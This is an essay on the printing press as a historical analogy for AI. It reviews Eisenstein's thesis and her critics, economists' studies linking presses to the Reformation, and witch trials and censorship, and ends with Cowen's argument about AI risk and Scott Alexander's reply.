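# The Printing Press as a Historical Analogy for Artificial Intelligence

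## What did printing change, according to Eisenstein, and why do other historians disagree?

In the 1450s Johannes Gutenberg began to print with movable type in his workshop in Mainz, Germany. Movable type consists of single metal letters that a workman set into a page, inked, pressed on paper and then took apart to use again. Until then Europeans had copied almost all their books by hand. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, the American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968) estimated that a hard-working copyist finished two books in a little under a year, while an early printed edition ran to between two hundred and a thousand copies. Pressing ink from a raised surface was an old technique, and printers in East Asia had movable type before Gutenberg did. Gutenberg combined reusable metal type, oil-based ink and a press in a process that other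 workshops could copy, and they soon did. The textbook *Revolutions in Communication* (2023) says that every city in Europe had at least one printing company by 1480, though Eisenstein's phrase, "major urban centers", is safer than "every city".

The Reformation, in which the Protestant churches broke from the Roman Catholic Church, began two generations after Gutenberg. Historians conventionally date it from 1517, when the German friar Martin Luther published ninety-five theses against the sale of indulgences, which were Church certificates that released their holders from penalties for sin. Luther's protest led to rival churches, Bibles in everyday languages and more than a century of religious conflict.

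Few people doubted that printing had played some part in all this, and Francis Bacon had long ago listed it with gunpowder and the compass among the inventions that changed the world. But when Eisenstein looked in the 1960s for an account of what exactly printing had changed, she could not find one book or even one long article. Her own account took about fifteen years. Eisenstein's two-volume *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) argued that historians had overlooked a revolution among people who could already read, in which print culture replaced scribal culture. Scribal culture is her term for the conditions of learning when every book was copied by hand, and print culture means the habits of reading, writing and scholarship that she attributes to printed books. She wrote about the Latin-reading elite of Western Europe and left unlettered artisans mostly to other historians.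 The French historian Roger Chartier explained that some scholars placed the essential break at writing itself, so it hardly mattered to them whether a text was handwritten or printed. Eisenstein thought this view hid a second fundamental break, the change from handwritten to printed books.

Her case starts with the number of books printing produced. The clerk in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* longed for a shelf of twenty books, which ten copyists would have needed a year to supply. Between 1481 and 1501, Venice's 268 printers produced about two million volumes, or roughly 370 a year each, enough to fill nearly nineteen such shelves (she rounded it to twenty). Costs also fell steeply. According to an early review of her book in The New York Review of Books, printing 1,025 copies of a Latin translation of Plato in 1484 cost about three times as much as a single manuscript copy.

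### Six features of print culture

Eisenstein thought that most historians had considered only how printing carried a book to more places, and that dissemination did more for the reader who stayed at home. A scholar who could afford a shelf of different books no longer had to travel between libraries, and he could compare them. When printers issued ancient and medieval maps that contradicted each other, they gave people a reason to resolve the contradictions. Printers also spread a good deal of nonsense. A collection of mystical writings that readers credited to an Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus, went through fifteen editions before 1500, and printers set hieroglyphs in type three centuries before anybody could read them.

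Standardization meant that readers in different places could read the same page. Eisenstein's best evidence is printers' mistakes. In 1631 an English Bible appeared without the word "not" in the commandment on adultery, and the authorities fined the printers. A copyist could make the same mistake, but only in one book. Copies of a printed edition were also similar enough that a printer could publish one list of errata for all of them. Eisenstein thought identical maps, diagrams and tables mattered even more than identical words.

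Printers also reorganized texts. While scribes cared about even, handsome letters, printers had to mark up the manuscript for the typesetters. They also had competitors, so anything that made a book easier to use helped to sell it. Title pages, running heads, numbered pages and indexes became common. An English collection of statutes from the early 1530s opened with a chronological table of the laws from 1327 to 1523, and many of its readers had never seen the history of Parliament laid out before. Eisenstein suspected that years of using such books made people more systematic in other work too. This is plausible but very hard to check.

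Hand copying tends to make a text worse, since each copyist adds errors to those he inherits. With printing, a publisher could improve a text in each new edition by correcting the errors readers had found and adding new material. Bibliographies, for example, grew quickly. In 1494 Johannes Tritheim published a modest list of church writers. By 1545 Conrad Gesner had a 1,300-page volume that listed 12,000 works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew.

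Eisenstein put most weight on typographical fixity, her term for the claim that printing preserved texts and kept them stable, so that later scholars could correct and build on them. Manuscripts burned, rotted and changed as they were copied. In 1417 a book hunter found a manuscript of Lucretius, the Roman poet of atomism. That manuscript has since vanished, and the poem's survival depended on a copy until a printer issued it in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600. Eisenstein wrote that "the preservation of the old, in brief, launched a tradition of the new." Scholars who no longer had to spend their energy saving old knowledge could add to it, and a stable record of what was already known let them tell when they had done so.

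The oddest item on her list is amplification, in which authors who thought they were reporting something new kept reinforcing the same old stories. If a hundred accounts of different battles each mention the Greek stand at Thermopylae, someone who reads them all encounters each battle once and Thermopylae a hundred times. The stories reinforced in this way differed from one language to another.

Eisenstein gave these features different weight in explaining each of the three great movements of the period. For the Renaissance, she emphasized preservation. Medieval scholars had revived ancient learning several times and lost much of it again. She argued that the Italian revival lasted because printers cast Greek type and issued grammars and standard editions just before French armies invaded Italy.

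More of these effects contributed to the Reformation. Earlier generations had blurred the divisions between heretics and the Church, or between kings and popes, but printed condemnations and decrees stayed on record. Kings loosened ties to Rome by granting local printers the profitable work of supplying the clergy with service books, which clerics had once controlled. Protestants read the Bible in their own languages, and its phrases appeared throughout their other reading far more than in Catholic countries.

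For modern science she relied on standardization, correction and fixity together. The historian Thomas Kuhn had written that astronomers' data did not change in any revolutionary way until half a century after Copernicus died in 1543. Eisenstein answered that Copernicus had lived through the very decades in which the contents of every scholar's bookshelf changed. At least one great astronomer would have agreed with her about books. In 1606, as Frasca-Spada and Jardine, in *Books and the Sciences in History*, relate, Johannes Kepler credited the flood of print with a new theology, a new jurisprudence and a new medicine. (He credited the flood itself to planetary conjunctions.)

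One difficulty for Eisenstein was that Copernicus's book, which put the sun at the centre, had no second edition until 1566. The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin concluded that printing did not speed up new theories. Eisenstein pointed instead to the Prutenic Tables, which Erasmus Reinhold computed from Copernicus's book and published in 1551. Astronomers used the tables widely, and many of them never opened the book itself.

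### Tycho Brahe as reader and as printer

Tycho Brahe was a Danish nobleman who measured the heavens more accurately than anyone before him. On 21 August 1560, when he was thirteen, a solar eclipse occurred when astronomers had predicted it would. According to MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, he immediately got a copy of the *Ephemerides* of Stadius, a book of predicted planetary positions based on the Prutenic Tables. Other almanacs still followed the Alfonsine Tables, which astronomers in Toledo had computed in the thirteenth century from Ptolemy's earth-centred theory. Those tables had been in print since 1483. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* dates Tycho's first recorded test of the two traditions to 1 May 1564, when he compared his observed longitudes of Venus, Mars, Saturn and Jupiter with the figures in Stadius and in a rival almanac by Carello. While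 still a student, he decided that neither set of tables was good enough. University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* calls better tables "the great objective" of his astronomy.

Eisenstein thinks printing largely explains Tycho Brahe's success as an astronomer. Tycho had no telescope, but while still in his teens he had two competing sets of predictions to compare side by side, which most earlier observers lacked. The tables contained errors, but the errors were much the same in every copy, so a discrepancy with the sky suggested a problem with the theory rather than a scribe's mistake. Later he could also print his own results. By 1592 he had compiled a catalogue of 777 stars, the first new star catalogue known in the Latin West since Ptolemy's.

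Adrian Johns, a historian of science, also discussed Tycho near the beginning of *The Nature of the Book* (1998), but he focused on the books Tycho made rather than the ones he bought, and asked why anyone should have believed them. According to a review in The Austin Chronicle, Tycho worked from a castle-observatory, printed his observations on his own press and delivered them himself to educated noblemen and universities. The reliability of his books therefore came from his rank, his money and his refusal to leave the job to ordinary booksellers. Johns attributes preservative power to "printing put to use in particular ways" (quoted in Williams, 2004, *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*). Even Tycho did not always succeed, since his star catalogue was printed for a book that was not finished and issued until 1602, after his death.

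Tycho is an extreme case for Johns to build on, since few astronomers owned a castle. Still, the University of Cambridge's *Early Modern Books* names two others, Regiomontanus and Johannes Schöner, who ran their own presses, and more who, like Kepler, oversaw the printing of their work. This supports Johns, because it shows that people who needed accurate numbers did not expect the press itself to make them accurate. It doesn't weaken Eisenstein's account of the teenage Tycho and his two almanacs. Both historians can be right, because she explains how Tycho came to distrust the old tables and Johns explains how other people came to trust the new ones.

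### Who made printed books trustworthy?

Johns used the example to support a much wider claim, that readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries could not be sure a printed book was genuine. Pirates reprinted books without permission and often altered them. As the historian Blair Worden summarized the argument in *Pens and Heads*, a reader could not know whether the author named on a book would have accepted responsibility for its contents. Johns thought that books gave readers as much trouble as manuscripts had, at least until the nineteenth century, and that where people did come to trust print, it was because somebody had worked to establish that trust.

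In London much of this work fell to the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, which kept a register of who held the right to print each title. According to the excerpts in Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of online reading notes, natural philosophers risked unauthorized versions of their work if they held it back, but had to submit to the Stationers' customs if they published it. Thieves routinely took the papers of the chemist Robert Boyle, who kept unusually full records so that readers could follow his experiments as if they had been in the room. The Royal Society, London's new scientific academy, responded with its own register, modeled on the Stationers', which recorded who made each discovery and when. It also chose fellows to read new books and report on them at a meeting, and members who had not read a book relied on these reports.

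Johns describes how Richard Atkyns, in the later seventeenth century, tried to show that printing in England belonged to the king. Atkyns published a tale in which the Crown had paid to lure a workman named Frederick Corsellis from Haarlem to Oxford, and he cited a manuscript in Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen. Antiquaries could not find the manuscript but largely believed him anyway. Printing had given them all the same text, but it did nothing to ensure that the text was true. The evidence that later discredited the related legend of a Haarlem inventor of printing came from a manuscript in which someone had struck the story out.

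How far this damages Eisenstein's argument depends on how strong a claim she made. Worden thought she had argued for the certainty of printed knowledge "less insistently than Johns's criticisms might suggest", and she had herself written about errors, errata and printed mystification. Johns, according to Kirkus Reviews, conceded that printed books brought a degree of fixity. His evidence is also narrower than his title suggests. Apart from Tycho, it comes largely from England and centres on the London trade, as Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book* observed. Evidence of the London guild's quarrels over copies cannot establish what happened in Venice or Basel.

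### The exchange of 2002

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* gave the two of them a forum, with an introduction by Anthony Grafton, a historian of Renaissance scholarship. He had reviewed Eisenstein's book in 1980 with admiration and some alarm. He wrote that she handled her facts so forcefully that they tended to end up "pulled out of shape" (reproduced in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*). As she admits in her preface, she worked from other historians' studies rather than archives, and Grafton traced many of her exaggerations to her aims and methods. He thought she had made the age of manuscripts look worse than it was. Scholars could already build large and varied libraries then, and some texts circulated in stable form. A fifteenth-century author prepared a fair copy and released it for others to reproduce, and he did this whether it went to a scribe or a printer.

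These objections damage Eisenstein's argument more than piracy does, because to show that printing caused a revolution she has to be right about what came before it as well as what came after. But they don't refute the difference in numbers, since a printer could turn one fair copy into several hundred books. By 2002 Grafton was emphasizing how much the history of the book owed her, writing that nobody had done more to shape it as a field.

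Eisenstein (2002) responded to Johns in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*. According to Williams, she called his book impressive in many respects and said the two of them agreed more than some reviewers had suggested. But she complained that his chronology casually skipped hundreds of years and conflated the spread of print shops in the fifteenth century with the industrialization of printing four centuries later. If books became dependable only with industrial presses, the revolution she had described almost disappears. She feared that a new generation of historians would have to start again with an unacknowledged revolution.

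In *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, Johns (2002) denied that he wanted to play printing down. He accepted that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history, and said he had meant to supplement Eisenstein's book rather than replace it. But he thought her account needed more than minor changes. Research since 1979 on how people read was hard to fit into it, and he wanted historians to ask how people in each place had made print reliable, where she had taken its reliability as given. Eisenstein ended the exchange with a three-page reply and did not change her mind. She later added an essay to the second edition of her abridged book, in which she responded to her critics and reaffirmed the communications revolution.

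### Forms to fill in

By the time the literary scholar Peter Stallybrass joined the argument, most specialists thought that Johns had finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Stallybrass held that her main point was stronger than she had realized, and that both she and her critics had been looking at the wrong objects. He wrote that printers print sheets of paper, not books. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, single sheets with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. In 1499 and 1500 one printer, Johann Luschner, produced 142,950 of them for the monastery of Montserrat. The indulgences that provoked Luther in 1517 were printed forms of this kind. Governments adopted printed forms too, and in 1515 the London printer Richard Pynson was printing blanks for collecting a royal tax.

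A clerk or an official had to fill in the name, the date and perhaps the place on each of these sheets by hand. Stallybrass therefore argues that the most radical effect of printing was to get far more people writing by hand. If he is right, the old question of how quickly print replaced manuscript rests on a mistake, because the two grew together.

He also cites the first British census of production, from 1907, in which books made up only 14 per cent of the value of printed goods. That figure is four centuries too late to be strong evidence here. The print runs of indulgences are much better evidence, although he acknowledges that indulgences made up a small share of the sheets early printers produced. Eisenstein wrote in her 1968 article that the calendars and indulgences from Mainz deserved at least as much attention as the famous Bibles, but she then focused mostly on scholars and their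 books. Johns's strongest objection also doesn't apply to blank forms, because nobody had to trust the author of a tax form.

### Was Eisenstein a technological determinist?

Critics have for decades accused Eisenstein of technological determinism, the view that a technology produces its social effects largely regardless of what people and institutions do with it. She anticipated the charge. In her preface, she insisted that the title means *an* agent of change, not *the* agent. She called it absurd to reduce the other developments of the period to a shift in communications, and said she wanted to explain why many causes, "long present, began to interact in new ways". She would have liked to name the early printer as the agent, but chose the press partly to simplify work for library cataloguers. A summary of her work in Rogers State University's *Sociocultural Systems* still describes her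 as treating the press as "the primary agent of change".

Eisenstein was not a determinist on the plain definition, because her account gives people a large role. Printers edit, index and compete, and kings grant privileges. She also spent part of a chapter on the different policies of Protestant and Catholic authorities towards the press. A milder version of the charge is fair. In her account, printers have to work to produce indexes and title pages, but texts seem to become permanent simply because they are printed, and Johns was right that she never properly explained how print culture grew out of print.

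Eisenstein and Johns both rank the coming of print among the great events of Western history. They also know that early printed books were full of errors, and accept that print made texts somewhat more stable. They still differ on when and how the decisive change happened. Eisenstein places it within a few decades of Gutenberg and credits the new process of duplication. Johns argues that people were still making print reliable centuries later, through guilds, registers and reputations, and thinks the outcome might have been different. Neither compared towns that had presses with towns that did not, as economists have since done.

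## What does the evidence show about printing, religion and political conflict?

Economists could compare towns with and without presses because printing spread unevenly. More than 120 cities had a press by 1480, as Zhao notes in *Rethinking “Distance From”* (2023). By 1500 the number had reached 205, according to Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011). That was about one in nine of the historic cities in his records, and forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press.

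### How soon did printing pay?

Ada Palmer, a historian of the Renaissance at the University of Chicago, thinks printing started slowly because nobody knew how to sell so many copies of one book. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, she said that Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven in his small town and went bankrupt. The bank that seized his press also failed, as did his apprentices. Printing began to work as a business in Venice, where a printer could give thirty captains ten copies each to take to thirty different cities. Book fairs then let printers trade a thousand copies of one title for a few copies each of many others. Palmer dates the first profits to the 1490s. Pamphlets followed in the 1510s and newspapers came later, and she treats all of these as waves of a single revolution.

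Her story about the Bibles conflicts with the best contemporary evidence. In March 1455 Enea Silvio Piccolomini, the future Pope Pius II, wrote to a cardinal that he had seen some sheets of the printed Bible at Frankfurt. He had been told that the edition was either 158 or 180 copies, and that every copy had a buyer before the work was finished. Historians generally accept a figure of about 180. Gutenberg did lose his workshop, but in a lawsuit over loans from Johann Fust, a private investor. Fust stayed in business, in partnership with Gutenberg's former assistant, Peter Schöffer, who was still printing in Mainz decades later.

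Palmer is right that distribution was a serious problem. Dittmar cites contracts in which carrying books about 360 kilometres added 20 per cent to their price, and reprinting a work in another city was usually cheaper than shipping it there. A set of printing equipment also cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. But printers are unlikely to have set up in more than 120 cities by 1480 if none of them had made money, and Nicolas Jenson, who printed in Venice in the 1470s, died rich. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Palmer's, that many early printers failed.

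Pamphlets suited this market much better than Bibles. They ran to about eight pages, and people could hide them easily or read them aloud to neighbours who could not read. Zhao cites one historian's estimate that German printers produced some ten million copies between 1518 and 1530. By the end of 1517 Luther's writings were in print as far away as Basel. Palmer gives seventeen days for a pamphlet to get from Wittenberg to London. A fast courier might have managed that, but Erasmus was still sending Thomas More a copy of the theses in March 1518, four months after Luther issued them.

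Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015) describes an analysis of more than 108,000 publications from German-speaking Europe, which found that religious content shifted abruptly from Catholic towards Protestant after 1517. This shows that printers joined the Reformation early, but it is harder to establish whether they made it succeed.

### Did a press make a city Protestant?

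Febvre and Martin called the idea that printing produced the Reformation "ridiculous". In *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the economist Jared Rubin tested it by recording which cities in Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

After adjusting for other differences between cities, Rubin found that those with a press were about 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11 points more likely in 1600. He found no clear effect for 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most. He adjusted for bishops, universities, population, trade and legal status, and for distance from Wittenberg and from Zurich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. Without these adjustments, cities with presses were if anything less likely to turn Protestant, because the Church was one of the printers' biggest customers and cities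 with bishops both attracted presses and resisted the Reformation.

Such adjustments can account only for measured factors, and nobody has good figures for how many people in each city could read in 1450. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, as Dittmar had before him.

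The argument relies on the fact that casting type was a trade secret. Durable type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and no one published instructions for casting it until 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned the craft in Mainz, or from someone who had. They travelled in search of customers and financial backing, and a printer with a profitable shop had little reason to move. A town near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press than a similar town far away. If being near Mainz affected a town's religion only by making a press more likely, then any extra Protestantism in the nearer towns must have come through their presses.

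The calculation has two stages. Rubin first predicted each city's chance of having a press from its distance and its other characteristics. He then used this predicted chance, in place of the actual press, to explain the city's religion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nearer towns were 20 points more likely to have a press and 10 points more likely to be Protestant. If the presses explain the whole religious difference, having a press must raise the chance of conversion by 10 ÷ 20, or 50 points. (Rubin's own model is more complicated because conversion is a yes-or-no outcome.)

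| Year | Effect of a press, after adjustments | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The effects in the right-hand column are very large. Rubin thinks the ordinary estimates are too low because presses clustered where the Church was strong, and his adjustments did not fully account for this. He attributes the decline after 1530 to politics, the Catholic recovery and the arrival of presses in more cities. In the journal version, Rubin (2014) put the effect in 1600 at 29 points "at minimum". This seems too confident, because a footnote to the 2012 draft reports that another standard method gave a negative but statistically insignificant estimate for 1600.

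His figures also leave out Italy, Spain, England and Scandinavia, because every city there ended up with the same religion as the rest of its country, which left the method nothing to compare. Italy stayed Catholic although it had 56 printing cities by 1500, more than any other country in Dittmar's table, while Sweden had one and became Lutheran. The estimates therefore describe what a press did mainly within the Holy Roman Empire, the princely states and self-governing cities that covered Germany and its neighbours. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Germany but doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere.

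### What could be wrong with distance from Mainz?

The instrument fails if nearness to Mainz affected religion by any route other than printing. Rubin checked some possible routes and found that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops or were self-governing before the press arrived. The sale of indulgences is harder to dismiss. In 1517, agents of Albert of Brandenburg, the archbishop of Mainz, were selling the indulgences that Luther attacked, which may have given nearby towns their own reasons to be angry with the Church.

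Zhao's objection is more general. Neighbouring towns resemble each other, so distance from almost any point on a map will correlate with almost anything that varies by region. She took an earlier analysis in which distance from Wittenberg predicted Protestantism, substituted 25 other places, and found that distance from 24 of them also predicted it. The same method implied that being close to Rome made a German city more likely to turn Protestant. She also simulated imaginary countries in which an outcome depended on distance from one point, and found that distance from an unrelated point looked statistically significant 94 per cent of the time. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raise the same concern about studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past.

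Her simulation is rather biased toward significant results, since it has no random noise and uses a thousand observations, so even a weak correlation counts as significant. Her other argument, that presses were already too widespread by 1480 for distance to matter, is weak because most towns still had no press in 1500. Dittmar had already tried a similar test, with better results. When he replaced Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect of printing.

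Dittmar studied the growth of cities as a sign of prosperity. Cities that adopted printing before 1500 had grown no faster than others in the fifteenth century, but they grew about 21 per cent more in the sixteenth. When he used distance from Mainz as an instrument for adoption, the estimate rose to 78 per cent, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to a tripling. Ports gained most of the advantage, perhaps because merchants there had the most use for printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. However, Rubin found no relation between distance from Mainz and sixteenth-century growth in his own set of cities. He took this as reassurance about his instrument, but Dittmar's higher estimate depends on that relation.

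*New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar 2013) uses the dates when printers died early and left their firms to widows or heirs, rather than relying on cities' locations. An early death is much closer to a chance event than a city's location is. Dittmar and Seabold (2017) found that competition among a city's printers predicted what they printed, and that Protestant printing was associated with changes in city institutions. The link between competition and content makes sense if a lone printer who depended on the council's business had more to lose from printing a banned pamphlet than a newcomer did.

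People also spread the Reformation. According to Naked Capitalism's *Spreading Like Wildfire* (2020), Luther's letters, travels and students, combined with existing trade routes, explain much of its success. Preachers then took the message to those who could not read. Presses probably helped cities in the Empire turn Protestant, but I would not trust any particular estimate of the effect in percentage points.

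### Witch-hunting manuals

Printing spread harmful ideas, including a new theory of witchcraft. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was ancient, but in the fifteenth century some theologians began to describe witches as members of an organized conspiracy with the devil. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published the *Malleus maleficarum*, which combined this theory with practical instructions for investigating and convicting witches. It had gone through 28 editions by 1650.

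Sociologists have compared those editions with the dates of the first witch trials in 553 Central European cities, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. When the number of editions over the previous ten years rose from an average of about one to nearly three, the odds that a city would begin trials were 30 per cent higher. Cities were also more likely to begin trials if their neighbours had done so or if they had good trade connections.

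The link to printing is weaker than it sounds, because living near a city that printed the manual made no difference, and the count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year. The result therefore means that trials began more often when printers were reissuing the manual, which they may have done because interest in witches was rising. The researchers reply that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, but this is stronger evidence against local demand than against demand across the whole region. Local government seems to have mattered a great deal. Self-governing cities had nearly six times the odds of starting trials, while members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, had odds 82 per cent lower than other cities.

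### From the Reformation to the wars of religion

The Thirty Years War, which devastated Germany between 1618 and 1648, began more than a century and a half after Gutenberg printed his Bible. Civil wars in France and the Dutch revolt against Spain began in between. To blame printing for these wars, one has to show that it helped divide the Church and that it strengthened the reasons this division led to war.

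Dittmar comes closest to making this argument. He noticed that printing cities did relatively badly in the Netherlands in the sixteenth century and in Germany in the seventeenth, and connected this with the fighting. Since print had been critical to the Reformation, he thought economists could not treat the wars as independent of printing. The conflict that printing promoted may have offset some of its economic benefits. However, he takes the link between print and war from historians and does not measure it.

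A religious revolt could turn into a long war without printing. Christian History Institute's *Preachers and printers* contrasts Luther with John Wycliffe in England and Jan Hus in Bohemia, whose writings had a limited circulation because they had no printing press. But after the Church burned Hus in 1415, his followers defeated several crusades and won the right to their own form of worship, all before Gutenberg printed anything. Their revolt stayed largely in Bohemia, however, which is consistent with the view that printing mattered.

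Rulers had many other reasons to fight. In an earlier interview, *Ada Palmer on Viking Metaphysics, Contingent Moments, and Censorship* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023), Palmer attributed the larger wars of the Renaissance to richer kings, better tax collection, bigger cities and more effective weapons, changes she dates from around 1400. Princes could also gain Church property by converting, and they watched each other. Cantoni (2010) argues that introducing the Reformation was legally risky for a German prince but became safer once powerful neighbours had done it.

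Dynastic ambition often led rulers into alliances across religious lines that pamphlets can't explain. In 1546 the Protestant duke Maurice of Saxony sided with the Catholic emperor against other Protestants, and received his cousin's title as a reward. During the Thirty Years War, Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Catholic Habsburgs, and later entered the war itself.

None of these studies estimates how much printing contributed to the wars. Rubin measured cities' religion, and Dittmar measured their population. Comparing towns with and without presses would not give an estimate either, because a war that started among towns with presses could also destroy towns without them. Printing probably made the religious split harder to contain, but any percentage put on its contribution to the fighting would be a guess.

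### Korea, China and the Ottoman Empire

China and Korea had movable type before Europe did, but neither had anything like the Reformation, which suggests that movable type does not have such effects by itself. Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024) dates movable characters in China to around 1000, and an eleventh-century Chinese writer described type made of baked clay. Korean monks printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377, and the Korean court set up a type foundry in 1403.

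In Korea the court controlled the main foundry and used it largely to print small editions for officials and scholars. In Europe before 1500, anyone with the money and the skill could open a print shop, because the trade was too new for the guilds to have rules about it. China had a large commercial book trade, but its printers mostly preferred carved wooden blocks to movable type, which required thousands of different characters. They could also store the blocks and print more copies whenever buyers appeared. So the script and the existing technology mattered as well as the institutions.

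The Ottoman Empire had presses early but made little use of them in its main written languages. Jewish refugees were printing in Hebrew in Constantinople by 1493, but the sultan did not permit Ibrahim Müteferrika to print books in Ottoman Turkish until 1727, and the permission excluded religious works. Müteferrika produced seventeen titles, in editions of roughly five hundred to a thousand copies. Older histories attribute the delay to printing bans issued by sultans in 1485 and 1515, but historians have not found the text of either decree. Scribes supplied the market well, and Arabic script was expensive to set in type.

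These cases show that movable type does not produce religious upheaval everywhere it arrives. They are less useful for identifying which institution made the difference, because the three societies differed from Luther's in too many other ways, such as having no pope for a reformer to defy.

### Censorship and licensing

European authorities were slow to treat printing as a danger, partly because they found it useful. Popes, for example, used it to promote a crusade against the Turks. In the mid-1480s the archbishop of Mainz forbade printers to issue German translations without approval. In 1515 a Church council required prior approval for all books, and in 1521 the emperor banned Luther's writings. Rome issued its first general Index of forbidden books in 1559.

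These rules worked best where one authority could enforce them. When a city council in the Empire banned a pamphlet, its printer could hope that a printer in the next city would reissue it. Printers also put false places of publication on their title pages, often naming Wittenberg. Kings had more power but could overreach. After Protestants posted attacks on the Mass around Paris in 1534, Francis I of France banned printing altogether but gave up the ban within weeks.

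England relied on licensing to control printing, and from 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the London guild, a near-monopoly of the trade in return for help policing it. The system broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that punished unlicensed printers. Many more pamphlets were then published, and one London bookseller collected some 22,000 pamphlets, newsbooks and other items over the next two decades. The political crisis had begun before the presses were free, as Charles I had already lost a war with the Scots and much of his authority, but the pamphlets then helped both sides recruit for the civil war that began in 1642.

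Censors were also poor judges of which books would matter. Palmer describes raids on illegal bookshops in eighteenth-century France where inspectors paid little attention to Voltaire, Rousseau and the *Encyclopédie*. They were much more alarmed by treatises on the Trinity by Jansenists, members of a strict Catholic movement.

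## What do Cowen and others conclude about AI from the printing press?

People who compare the printing press with computers have often drawn one main lesson, that it is hard to predict what a new medium will do to a whole society. It is harder than predicting which books will matter, and the French inspectors who ignored Voltaire failed at that even with his books in their hands. James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the lesson to the internet in *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998). He called the press the first one-to-many medium and networked computers the first many-to-many medium, and expected equally deep changes from them. Since nobody had planned the Reformation, he thought unintended consequences would dominate again, and he advised governments to leave the internet unregulated. He added that societies which regulated printing had suffered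 for it. England fits this claim poorly, because it licensed its press for most of the period up to 1695, and Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687 with an official licence on the title page.

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, credited the printing press with letting empirical knowledge replace religious doctrine in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic. He thought AI was about to upset the order that followed. He returned to the subject in a 2021 book, *The Age of AI*, written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In February 2023, the three contrasted the two technologies in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that the press caused a profusion of human thought, while AI distils it and leaves people with answers that nobody can fully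 explain.

### Cowen's argument

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published the best-known version a month later. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that most living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country dominated the world, and technology did not change radically. AI was about to end the second condition, and wars over Ukraine or Taiwan might end the first. His argument then goes roughly like this:

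1. Nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of what it would change, and the same was true of fire and fossil fuels.
2. AI is a change of that kind.
3. So detailed long-run forecasts about AI deserve little confidence, including forecasts of human extinction.
4. Printing was worth having in spite of the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler.
5. The calm is ending with or without AI, so nobody can choose to keep it.
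6. So "we should take the plunge."

Cowen calls the third step radical agnosticism, the position that every specific long-run scenario is unlikely. He thinks so many clever people disagree with him because destroying is easier than creating, which makes it easier to describe how everything could end than how it could keep working. He also thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they talk about the future. He still supports research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

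The first premise is slightly too strong. When the archbishop of Mainz restricted German translations in the 1480s, he feared that untrained readers would misjudge Scripture if they could read it in their own language, and from the Church's point of view, they did so thirty years later. He did not foresee Protestant churches or the Thirty Years War, but he identified the right danger, and a ruler may not need to foresee more than that to decide on a policy.

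Cowen's idea of a bubble is also doubtful. In her 2023 essay *We are an information revolution species*, Palmer wrote that people have been living through an information revolution for twenty generations. If she is right, people today have more experience with this kind of change than Cowen allows.

The fourth premise is a judgement that people make five centuries later, when they enjoy the benefits and others have suffered the harms. Cowen says that anyone redoing history would take the press "in a heartbeat", and he is probably right about his readers, but a Saxon farmer living through the Thirty Years' War in the 1630s might have hesitated.

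### Does uncertainty make AI safe?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten. He summarized Cowen as arguing that nobody has any idea what AI will do, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander objected that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, nobody would be comforted by not knowing what it was going to do.

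Alexander then looked for a better argument behind Cowen's remark that all possible futures are distant ones. Perhaps extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so about 1 per cent likely. But counting scenarios gives a probability only if they are equally likely, and nobody has shown that they are. If counting were enough, anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts. Alexander himself put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent.

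He made a similar mistake himself when he wrote that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50 per cent. Complete ignorance doesn't determine a probability, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The chance that AI will kill everyone is a half if the only other option is that it won't, but a third if the options are that it will kill everyone, enslave everyone or do neither, and all three are treated alike.

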